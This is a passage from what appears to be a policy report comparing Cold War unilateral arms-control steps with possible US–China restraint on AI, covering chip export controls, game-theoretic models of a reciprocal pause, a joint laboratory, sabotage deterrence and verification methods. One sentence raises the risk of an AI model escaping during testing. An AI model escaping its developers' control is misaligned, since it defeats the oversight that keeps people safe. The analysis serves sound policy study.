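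These weapons had lost much of their purpose. Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, so many of the short-range American weapons in Europe could reach only countries that were now friendly. Bush also had an urgent reason to act, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev the month before and thousands of Soviet tactical warheads were spread across republics that might soon become independent. An American withdrawal gave Gorbachev a reason to bring them back under central control.

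Bush telephoned Gorbachev on the day of the announcement to warn him. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with cuts that matched and sometimes exceeded the American ones, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he also promised to reduce Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, which was 1,000 below the limit in the treaty he and Bush had signed that July. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, by Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, contains a summary of the Soviet plan. The summary gives 2000 as the date for dealing with warheads for tactical missiles and artillery, and includes a boast that the scope of the work surpassed American efforts.

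Russia Matters presents this as another success for Osgood's approach. The response was the fastest of the six cases, but Gorbachev needed little persuading. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, and Soviet officials calculated how much money they would save by cutting the weapons. Bush gave a near-bankrupt government a reason to do what it already wanted to do. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of how a confident and hostile rival would respond.

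Neither side had any right to inspect the other's cuts. In November 1991, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of Moscow's tactical warheads but doubted that he could carry them out, according to an assessment reproduced by the Center for History and New Media. The Soviet Union dissolved the next month. Yeltsin renewed the pledges in January 1992, and by May Russia had collected the tactical warheads from the other former republics, which removed the danger that worried Bush most.

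Outsiders could more easily see warheads leave a base than confirm that they had been dismantled. In 2004, an American official said that Russia did not seem to have kept all its commitments. Moscow replied that the measures had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. The United States has since begun work on a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, which would reverse one of Bush's withdrawals. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) reassessed the initiatives when formal US–Russian treaties were breaking down. Parallel pledges are appealing at such times because they need no negotiation, but a government that suspects a violation has no agreed text or inspector to appeal to.

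### The pledge not to destroy satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind. The United States gave up little by making this pledge. It had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it had the most to lose from debris because it depends on satellites more than any other country. Other countries could easily check the pledge because such a test leaves wreckage that they can track by radar for years.

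More than 30 countries made the same pledge. That December, 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling for an end to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and China and Russia were among the nine that voted against it. Chinese and Russian diplomats objected that the pledge restricted one type of test after the United States had already mastered it and did not limit other American space weapons. They preferred their own draft treaty banning weapons placed in space. The United States has long rejected that draft because it would allow ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which both countries have tested, and because nobody has a good way to verify it.

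In the three years after the pledge, neither China nor Russia carried out another destructive missile test against a satellite. They may have been informally matching the restraint, or they may have had no need to test. China last carried out such a test in 2007, so its behaviour does not appear to have changed. The pledge did not cover other ways of attacking satellites, and in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for that purpose.

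### What separated the answered steps from the others?

| Step | Military cost to the initiator | Could the rival check? | What the rival did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests (1958) | Disputed | Large tests, but not small underground ones | Joined after seven months | Almost three years |
| American halt to atmospheric tests (1963) | Low | Yes | Agreed to a treaty within seven weeks | The treaty is still in force |
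| American renunciation of biological weapons (1969) | Low | Hardly | Signed a convention and broke it in secret | The United States still keeps it |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests (1985) | Moderate | Yes, increasingly | Continued testing | Almost 19 months |
| American withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons (1991) | Low | Withdrawals partly, destruction hardly | Matched it within eight days | Largely kept at first, with later doubts about Russia |
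| American pledge on anti-satellite tests (2022) | Low | Yes | Rejected the pledge but did not test | At least three years |

A rival's response to a unilateral step depends on how much the rival would lose by doing the same. That can be far more than the first government loses, since governments naturally choose steps that mean giving up little. In 1991, the American and Soviet governments both had thousands of weapons they wanted to get rid of. A weapon that cripples satellites, by contrast, is worth more to China than to the United States, because American forces rely on satellites more heavily. Low military value is a more obvious explanation for the successes, but it fits the table poorly, because Nixon and Harris also gave up things their countries hardly needed and neither got an honest promise in return.

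McDonnell makes a similar point about Open Skies, Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The offer was formally reciprocal, but the Soviet Union already knew where the main American bases were, while the United States did not know where the Soviet ones were. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when neither expects to gain more than the other, leaders think about the long term and cheating is hard to hide.

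The withdrawals of 1991 are an exception to his last condition, since either side could have hidden warheads. Visibility seems to matter more for whether restraint lasts than for whether it begins. The Soviet Union could cheat on biological weapons for two decades because nobody could see inside its laboratories, but everyone would have known if it had tested a bomb in the atmosphere. Still, Gorbachev's first moratorium shows that a rival can see restraint and refuse to match it.

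Secure retaliatory forces help explain why governments took these risks. By the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so Bush and Gorbachev could each withdraw every nuclear artillery shell without leaving their countries defenceless. But both sides also had these forces when unilateral steps went unanswered, so the forces cannot explain why the responses differed.

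The explanation that best fits these cases is that rivals reciprocated when their leaders already wanted a deal. Khrushchev had accepted talks before Kennedy's speech, and Gorbachev had proposed similar cuts before Bush announced his. Reagan did not want to stop testing in 1985, and neither Beijing nor Moscow wanted the American pledge on satellites. The explanation is circular if the only evidence that leaders wanted a deal is that they made one, so it needs documents showing what they wanted beforehand, which exist for 1963 and 1991. If this explanation is right, a unilateral step mostly speeds up a response that the rival was already inclined to give.

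Six chosen cases cannot establish a rule. The four conditions discussed here can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. The cases are also well known partly because something dramatic followed them, and historians have less reason to write about a small gesture that everyone ignored. Finally, the cases are not independent. Officials in 1963 remembered how the earlier moratorium had ended, which was one reason to settle for a ban they could monitor without inspectors.

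The record also contains little evidence about China, which neither initiated nor was the intended partner in the first five exchanges and rejected the sixth. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has unilaterally promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States has never made the same promise. American officials doubt that China would keep its promise in a war, and they worry that allies under American protection would feel less safe if Washington followed. Chinese officials could cite the American refusal as evidence that the United States does not reciprocate unilateral restraint.

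### Why AI is harder to give up than a weapon

A nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves debris in the air, and a missile that destroys a satellite leaves wreckage in orbit, but an AI training run leaves no such evidence. A large run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, but an observer outside the building cannot easily tell whether the machines are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions. Software is also easier to hide than a warhead, because a company that deletes a model in front of witnesses could keep a copy on a few disks. Verifying limits on AI is therefore more like verifying limits on biological weapons than detecting nuclear tests. The same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes, and even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had stopped the forbidden work.

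AI is also much more valuable in peacetime than nuclear tests or tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests had no commercial market, and the Soviet government expected to save money by giving up its tactical weapons. Few limits on AI development would save the United States or China money, and Beijing wants AI to improve its factories and public services as well as its armed forces.

A lead in nuclear weapons also had diminishing returns. Once each superpower could destroy the other, a better warhead changed little, so three years without tests did not threaten either country's survival. In AI, a small lead could keep growing if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and the follower could then not feel safe at any level of capability. A government that expects this will be as reluctant to try restraint as Reagan was to give up his missile defence research, and probably more so.

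Existing nuclear arsenals would somewhat reduce the danger of falling behind in AI. A country that fell behind could still threaten nuclear retaliation, unless its rival could use AI to find its submarines, disable its command systems or shoot down its missiles. Whether AI restraint resembles the successful arms control cases may therefore depend partly on how long nuclear deterrence remains secure. Both governments could make restraint in AI less frightening by keeping their arsenals safe from a surprise attack, even if they agreed on nothing about AI.

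Finally, private companies build most AI systems. Kennedy could end American atmospheric tests with one speech because the government owned the weapons and the test sites. To halt AI training, a president would need legal authority over private companies, which could challenge the order in court. The US export controls of June 2026 restricted access to models, not research. China's government has more power over its companies, but it would still have to find out what they were doing. The difference from the Cold War is one of degree, because government weapons laboratories also pressed publicly for more tests.

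### Where the comparison holds

The rush to test nuclear weapons in 1958 shows the risk of announcing a limit before it takes effect. Eisenhower added tests because he was considering a pause. If Washington and Beijing announced that they would limit training runs in six months, companies in both countries would have a strong reason to start their largest runs right away. A limit that took effect immediately would avoid this but would leave companies no time to adapt.

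A company that paused training could still collect data, buy chips and design its next model, then restart within days of an agreement's collapse. A rival that had moved its engineers to other work would then be in the position of the United States in September 1961. Each side would therefore want to stay ready to restart, and could mistake the other's readiness for a plan to cheat.

Offers also arouse suspicion when their timing suits the side making them. Moscow proposed a moratorium just after finishing its tests. Eisenhower was angry but eventually accepted, after extending his own test series, which made the bargain less one-sided. Chinese commentators make a similar complaint about American calls to slow down while the United States is ahead. Eisenhower's response suggests that a self-serving offer can still be worth taking if the other side gets something from it.

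Technical discoveries can weaken an AI agreement as they weakened the first moratorium. In January 1959, American scientists learned that cheating was easier than they had thought, though the Soviet Union had done nothing to make it easier. A new training method that needed a tenth of the computing power would similarly weaken a limit defined by computing power. The limit would no longer restrict what mattered, and the governments would trust each other less even though their companies had complied in good faith.

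The Limited Test Ban Treaty is perhaps the closest model for what Washington and Beijing might realistically do. It banned the tests that polluted other countries' air but let the competition continue through underground testing. An AI equivalent would restrict something that other countries can see and that harms them, such as the public release of models that help people make biological weapons, while companies continued to develop more capable systems in private. Such a limit could prevent a good deal of harm, but like any limit on release, it would do little about a model that escapes during testing.

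## Does an advantage in computing power make a deal more or less likely?

The United States has far more AI computing power than China and decides who may buy most of the world's best chips. It could offer China access to these chips in return for a limit on AI development, or threaten to cut off access if China refuses. But Beijing might see any such limit as another way to keep China behind.

### What American chips can China buy or rent?

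The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

Trump then reopened part of the market. In August 2025, his administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December, he approved sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, and raised the government's share to 25 percent (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Trump gave up bargaining leverage for revenue, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he did not seem to have received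 anything from China in return.

China bought few H200 chips. FDD reported in December that the Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidy programmes. By September 2026 Beijing was still avoiding the H200 to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Chinese companies could more easily refuse American chips at home because they were renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore as US export controls tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the customer received no hardware.

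BIS reversed this position in a rule it released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest American training clusters have more than 100,000.

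National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed, if a data centre later rents them to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications for overseas data centres case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

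The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may also face legal challenges. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the agency doubted it already had that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### How many chips can China make?

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese output has probably grown since, but two bottlenecks remain. The Dutch government has not let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, sell them to China, and Chinese companies have trouble making enough high-bandwidth memory.

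The future size of the American advantage depends on whether China can overcome these problems. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

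| American policy | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rent computing power to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

(These ratios are not comparable with the 16-to-one estimate from the Institute for Progress, which covers only leading AI companies.)

If Chinese production would develop the same way under either policy, strict controls clearly widen the gap. If the controls make Chinese production succeed, the gap is five to one under both policies, and Washington has given up the revenue without widening it. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance under either policy.

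Strict controls would also double the gap in 2027, to 12 to one. But if Chinese production then succeeded, the gap would fall by more than half within three years. A Chinese government that expected this would have good reason to delay negotiations, unless it thought the race would be over before 2030.

### Why might a shortage of chips bring China to the table?

China has less computing power than the United States, so it has more reason to expect to lose an AI race. That should make it willing to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The United States can also offer more, because its advantage lets it slow down with less risk of falling behind.

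According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and American supporters of tight chip controls argue that the United States can pace its own development only if it also slows China down. On this view, American restraint depends on chip controls, whether or not Beijing agrees to anything.

Some supporters of pressure want only a narrow agreement. An opinion writer for Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, proposes a "competition floor", under which the two countries would coordinate on dangers that cross borders, but the United States would otherwise tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is doubtful about anything more ambitious. It argues that China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to promise human control of nuclear weapons. It also notes that Chinese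 leaders have never had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and dangerous activities.

### Throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on 6 October, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using American power over China's development as a threat. They start from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) warned that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out with an opponent whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance.

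A simple freeze would offer China too little because it would preserve the American lead. Washington would have to offer a mutual deal that did not leave China permanently behind, and be prepared to restrict China's AI development if it refused. If China agreed, both countries would slow down and Washington would not carry out the threat.

Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict, and the November rule provides a way to do it. BIS could approve licences for rented computing power while China observed a limit, then refuse them after a violation. Renting suits this purpose better than selling because the United States cannot take back chips once they are in China.

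To see what such a threat could achieve, suppose each country values winning the race at 1, losing it at −4 and calling it off on equal terms at 0. The table shows each country's expected payoff from racing.

| American chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 70% | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | −3.5 |

If permanent second place is as bad as losing, China values it at −4 and will refuse it however poor its chances are, since even a 10 percent chance of winning is better than none. This expresses Goldstein and Salib's premise numerically. A deal that left China behind for only a few years might be worth −3 to China. China would refuse that deal if the American chance of winning were 70 percent, because racing would be worth −2.5. If throttling would raise that chance to 90 percent, racing would be worth −3.5 and China would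 accept. The threat of throttling can therefore get Washington better terms, but not permanent superiority.

Carrying out the threat could also make Washington lose interest in an equal deal. At 70 percent it would prefer the deal to racing, but at 90 percent it would rather race. Even at 90 percent, though, it would prefer the deal if it thought racing carried more than about an 11 percent risk of a shared disaster as bad as losing.

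### Would Beijing believe the threat?

Beijing has recent evidence that Washington might back down. Trump did so in 2025 after China retaliated effectively in the trade war, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. NDTV reported that American officials still had to avoid provoking new Chinese restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. In the example above, throttling raises the value of racing for the United States by 1, so its threat to throttle is not credible if Chinese retaliation would lower its payoff by more than that.

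The American government is also divided. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the announcement said it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle course is more likely than either of its scenarios, partly because of concern about Chinese retaliation.

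Washington could make the threat more believable by developing other sources of rare earths. Congress could also write the controls into law, and GZERO Media expects it to add some controls to the annual defence bill. That would make it harder for a president to abandon them under pressure, but also harder to lift them as a reward.

Beijing has to believe this promise of a reward as well as the threat. It has little reason to comply if it expects Washington to throttle it anyway, and in the example Washington gains from throttling whether or not China agrees to slow down. The United States has also spent four years tightening and loosening chip controls for reasons unrelated to Chinese restraint on AI. A law that automatically lifted particular controls when China met specified conditions would address both problems, though the present Congress seems very unlikely to pass one.

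### What do the controls look like from China?

The Fudan University institute director who called for "reciprocal constraints" in Global Times also described how American controls could make agreement harder. He says restrictions lead China to strengthen its own innovation and defences, which Washington sees as a new threat and answers with more restrictions. He argues that Washington mistakes a possible narrowing of the technological gap for actual harm to American security. If he is right, a Chinese promise to slow down would not end the pressure, because Washington would object to any Chinese progress.

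Chinese experts voiced much the same suspicion in Global Times in September. But another group at Fudan University sounded more hopeful in May. Its *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited that month's summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI, even as competition in advanced technology intensified. Chip controls were in force then too, so they do not rule out talks. It is less clear whether China would accept a limit on development while the controls remain.

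Western critics make a similar case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China. It adds that China's frontier companies are civilian and focus on civilian uses, so the controls deny China benefits in medicine and green technology. Its claim about safety rules is a little too strong, because the two governments agreed to an incident channel despite the controls, although they did not agree to limit development.

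It is less clear that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" it, while the Carnegie Endowment points out that it long predates them. The controls could have sped up a drive that had already begun. If Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, removing the controls now would not end the programme. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that this is the case.

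Rented computing power may have slowed the shift to Chinese chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that offshore data centres drew Chinese customers away from China's own chip factories, and that this was a deliberate trade-off rather than a loophole. The November rule closes that route and could send those customers to Huawei. Washington would then have more leverage over the next year or two, but less after that.

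### Is it easier to make a deal when the two sides are level?

Goldstein and Salib argued in March 2025 that the case for cooperation is strongest when the two countries are level. They illustrated this with a footrace whose loser is shot, but they also considered what they call a race with momentum, which has no finish line and in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring a 5 percent military or economic advantage, while AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent, so the second five points of lead add three times as much as the first. Two level countries have the least to gain from the next step, and either can cancel the other's gain by matching it, so Goldstein and Salib conclude that they should race less.

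This seems to contradict the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a close race is usually the most dangerous. In both models, being first matters more than the size of the lead, so a small step forward is worth most when the two sides are level. This assumption fits better than the momentum curve if the first country to reach superintelligence takes everything. A close race would then be the most dangerous time to have no agreement, but also a good time to negotiate one, because in the table above both countries prefer an equal deal to racing whenever the American chance of winning is between 20 and 80 percent.

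A large gap in computing power gives the leader little reason to stop and makes the follower suspicious of a freeze. If American chip controls succeeded completely, China would want an agreement badly, but the United States might see no need for one.

Parity also changes how much warning each side gets if the other cheats. Suppose both countries halt, a secret programme gains a month of progress every month, and a 12-month lead would be decisive. If the United States starts six months ahead, China needs 18 months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, and the United States needs only six. If they start level, each needs 12. Parity therefore gives Washington less warning and Beijing more. A US lead that makes an agreement look safe to Washington may make it look unsafe to Beijing.

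### Could the two countries build the best AI together?

In April 2025 Goldstein and Salib proposed a way to create parity deliberately. They ruled out disarmament because it would also deprive both countries of the civilian benefits of advanced AI. But AI models can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could remove its own advantage by sharing its best model, though it might secretly keep a better one.

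One proposal is to create a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world. It would combine a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a model is worth far less to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

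The laboratory would make the agreement easier to verify, because inspectors would only need to know that no other laboratory had a better model. It would also make a breakdown less frightening, because both countries would be left with the same model and similar expertise, whereas a collapsed freeze would leave China behind.

However, Washington would have to give up most of its advantage in computing power and share knowledge that American companies now try to keep from China. Either country could also combine what it learned in the joint laboratory with secret work of its own. The laboratory would not necessarily slow AI development, either. To remain the best in the world, it would have to advance at least as fast as every competitor, so the two governments would still need to restrain their own companies. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be more careful because the two countries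 would no longer be racing each other, but that depends on the laboratory not having to race anyone else.

### Sabotage as leverage

A country with less computing power could threaten to damage its rival's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the basis of nuclear deterrence. The paper is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that seemed close to dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with a covert cyberattack to ruin a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

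If the threat works, it helps the follower most. Even a 90 percent chance of finishing first is worth little to Washington if China can stop the last step, so an agreement becomes attractive again. The threat would also make throttling less valuable, because a larger lead in computing power would no longer guarantee victory.

But the follower would have to know when to sabotage its rival's AI, and its intelligence agencies may not be able to tell how close that AI is to a decisive capability. If the follower waits for proof, it may be too late, and if it acts early, it may attack an ordinary commercial project. Sabotage may also delay the rival only briefly, since developers can keep copies of their models and spread training across several sites. The follower would then have to attack repeatedly while its rival improved its defences.

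The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked and still retaliate. Under MAIM, a country has to strike a nuclear-armed rival before that rival succeeds. Goldstein and Salib say it is hotly contested whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could itself prompt pre-emptive attacks. It also points out that Taiwan makes the advanced chips American companies rely on, so a Chinese government that thought those companies were nearing AGI might act against the island rather than a data centre in Texas.

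Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance on how sabotage might escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspections. Governments that could agree on these measures might also be able to agree on a limit, and inspectors would help with either.

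## What would a reciprocal pause need in order to last?

If the United States and China paused together, neither would be catching up in the meantime, so they could stop for longer than either could alone. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent after a pause of the same length by the leader alone. But a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the figure is 7 percent. (If the first country to finish does not remove the danger from the other, it is 79 percent.)

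Each country would still be tempted to attempt a breakout, a secret advance meant to gain a decisive lead before the other can respond. Whether the pause lasts depends on how well each can detect a breakout and how much time it then has to respond.

### Joining, monitoring, cheating and responding

Gan models the agreement as a game. The leader proposes how much monitoring both countries will pay for, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring immediately, and each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or advance in secret. If one cheats and inspectors find out in time, the other decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

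The table shows the payoffs in Gan's main example, before the cost of monitoring.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |

Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and assumes the countries share control equally unless one breaks out. He sets the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause and 40 percent if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, so if both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

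The game is easiest to solve backwards. A country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A potential cheater therefore gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't, compared with 2.5 for pausing honestly. Cheating is no better than pausing honestly if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

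The amount of monitoring required depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. If inspectors would make m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m, which comes to 0.86 for each country. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so both are willing to join.

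A reciprocal pause can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Here that means 27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5, so the response window w must be at least 6.89 months. Even then a pause isn't certain, because both countries racing is also a stable outcome.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. A defence ministry that doubted its rival's judgement might want much better odds.

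### Why does time work against a pause?

During the pause, companies keep installing chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

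| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. The two countries could still deter a breakout after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the pause.

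If an agreement also stopped computing power from growing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up no matter when it started. However, the two countries would have to give up much of the civilian growth that a pause on new models was supposed to allow. New research methods that needed less computing power could also shorten the catch-up time.

### What would make the pause last longer?

Gan varies his assumptions to see how long the agreement could hold.

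| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower relies less on diffusion (61 percent of its initial progress) | 8.0 |
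| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the risk during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, so each country has more to lose by cheating and can justify more monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the planned 36-month pause. A secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

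A follower with the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. The two countries could still start a pause if monitoring cost half as much. Given the estimates of Chinese computing power discussed earlier, the row with less diffusion probably describes China better than Gan's main example does. If so, a pause could hold for only eight months without cheaper monitoring or some other help.

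These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. They come from a single-author paper, and the author says that no evidence guided the values he chose for survival and control. The risks in the game are also much lower than in the rest of his paper, where the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 percent with a 36-month joint pause and 80 percent with a race. If governments believed those figures, the leader would rather let its rival win than race, so it would not restart after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart would become credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

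Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains nothing by breaking out. The dates could therefore be wrong in either direction, but the mechanism holds more generally. As long as computing power grows, a secret programme needs less and less time, so a detection system that is fast enough at the start may be too slow two years later.

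### Could Plan A's five-year pause hold?

The most detailed proposal for a reciprocal pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

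Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They develop AI under joint regulation until 2035, pause when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs take place only in audited clusters, and researchers must work in the open. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

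A five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Extending his equations to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of just over a month. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes, and inspectors, politicians and engineers would have only weeks to detect a breakout, agree on what it meant and restart.

Under Plan A, inspectors would have had six years of practice before the pause, an advantage that Gan's model leaves out. Open research would also make monitoring cheaper. But it would remove most of the American lead, and in Gan's model a pause between equals is harder to sustain. Two equal countries can hold a pause until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead would be decisive, but they cannot start one if a six-month lead would be enough. Open research therefore helps only if it makes cheating much easier to detect.

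A shorter, renewable pause would fit the model better than a fixed five-year one. At each renewal, the two governments could check whether detection had become fast enough for the computing power that existed by then. Renewals would also give them more opportunities to end the pause.

### What can inspectors check today?

Some of the checks in Plan A need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that, if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits, but companies would have to build that function into the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because large-scale AI development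 needs a lot of physical equipment.

Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder, even from inside the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to monitor compliance and finds that those for checking chip use still need substantial research.

| What inspectors want to check | Main methods | Could they start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Counting and cameras | Yes, if they have access |
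| Known data centres | Visits, records and resident inspectors | Yes, if they have access |
| Large training runs at known sites | Chip-use records and automated code review | Only partly |
| Hidden data centres | Whistleblowers, intelligence, and power and trade records | Yes, but they could miss some |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers and code review | Only partly |

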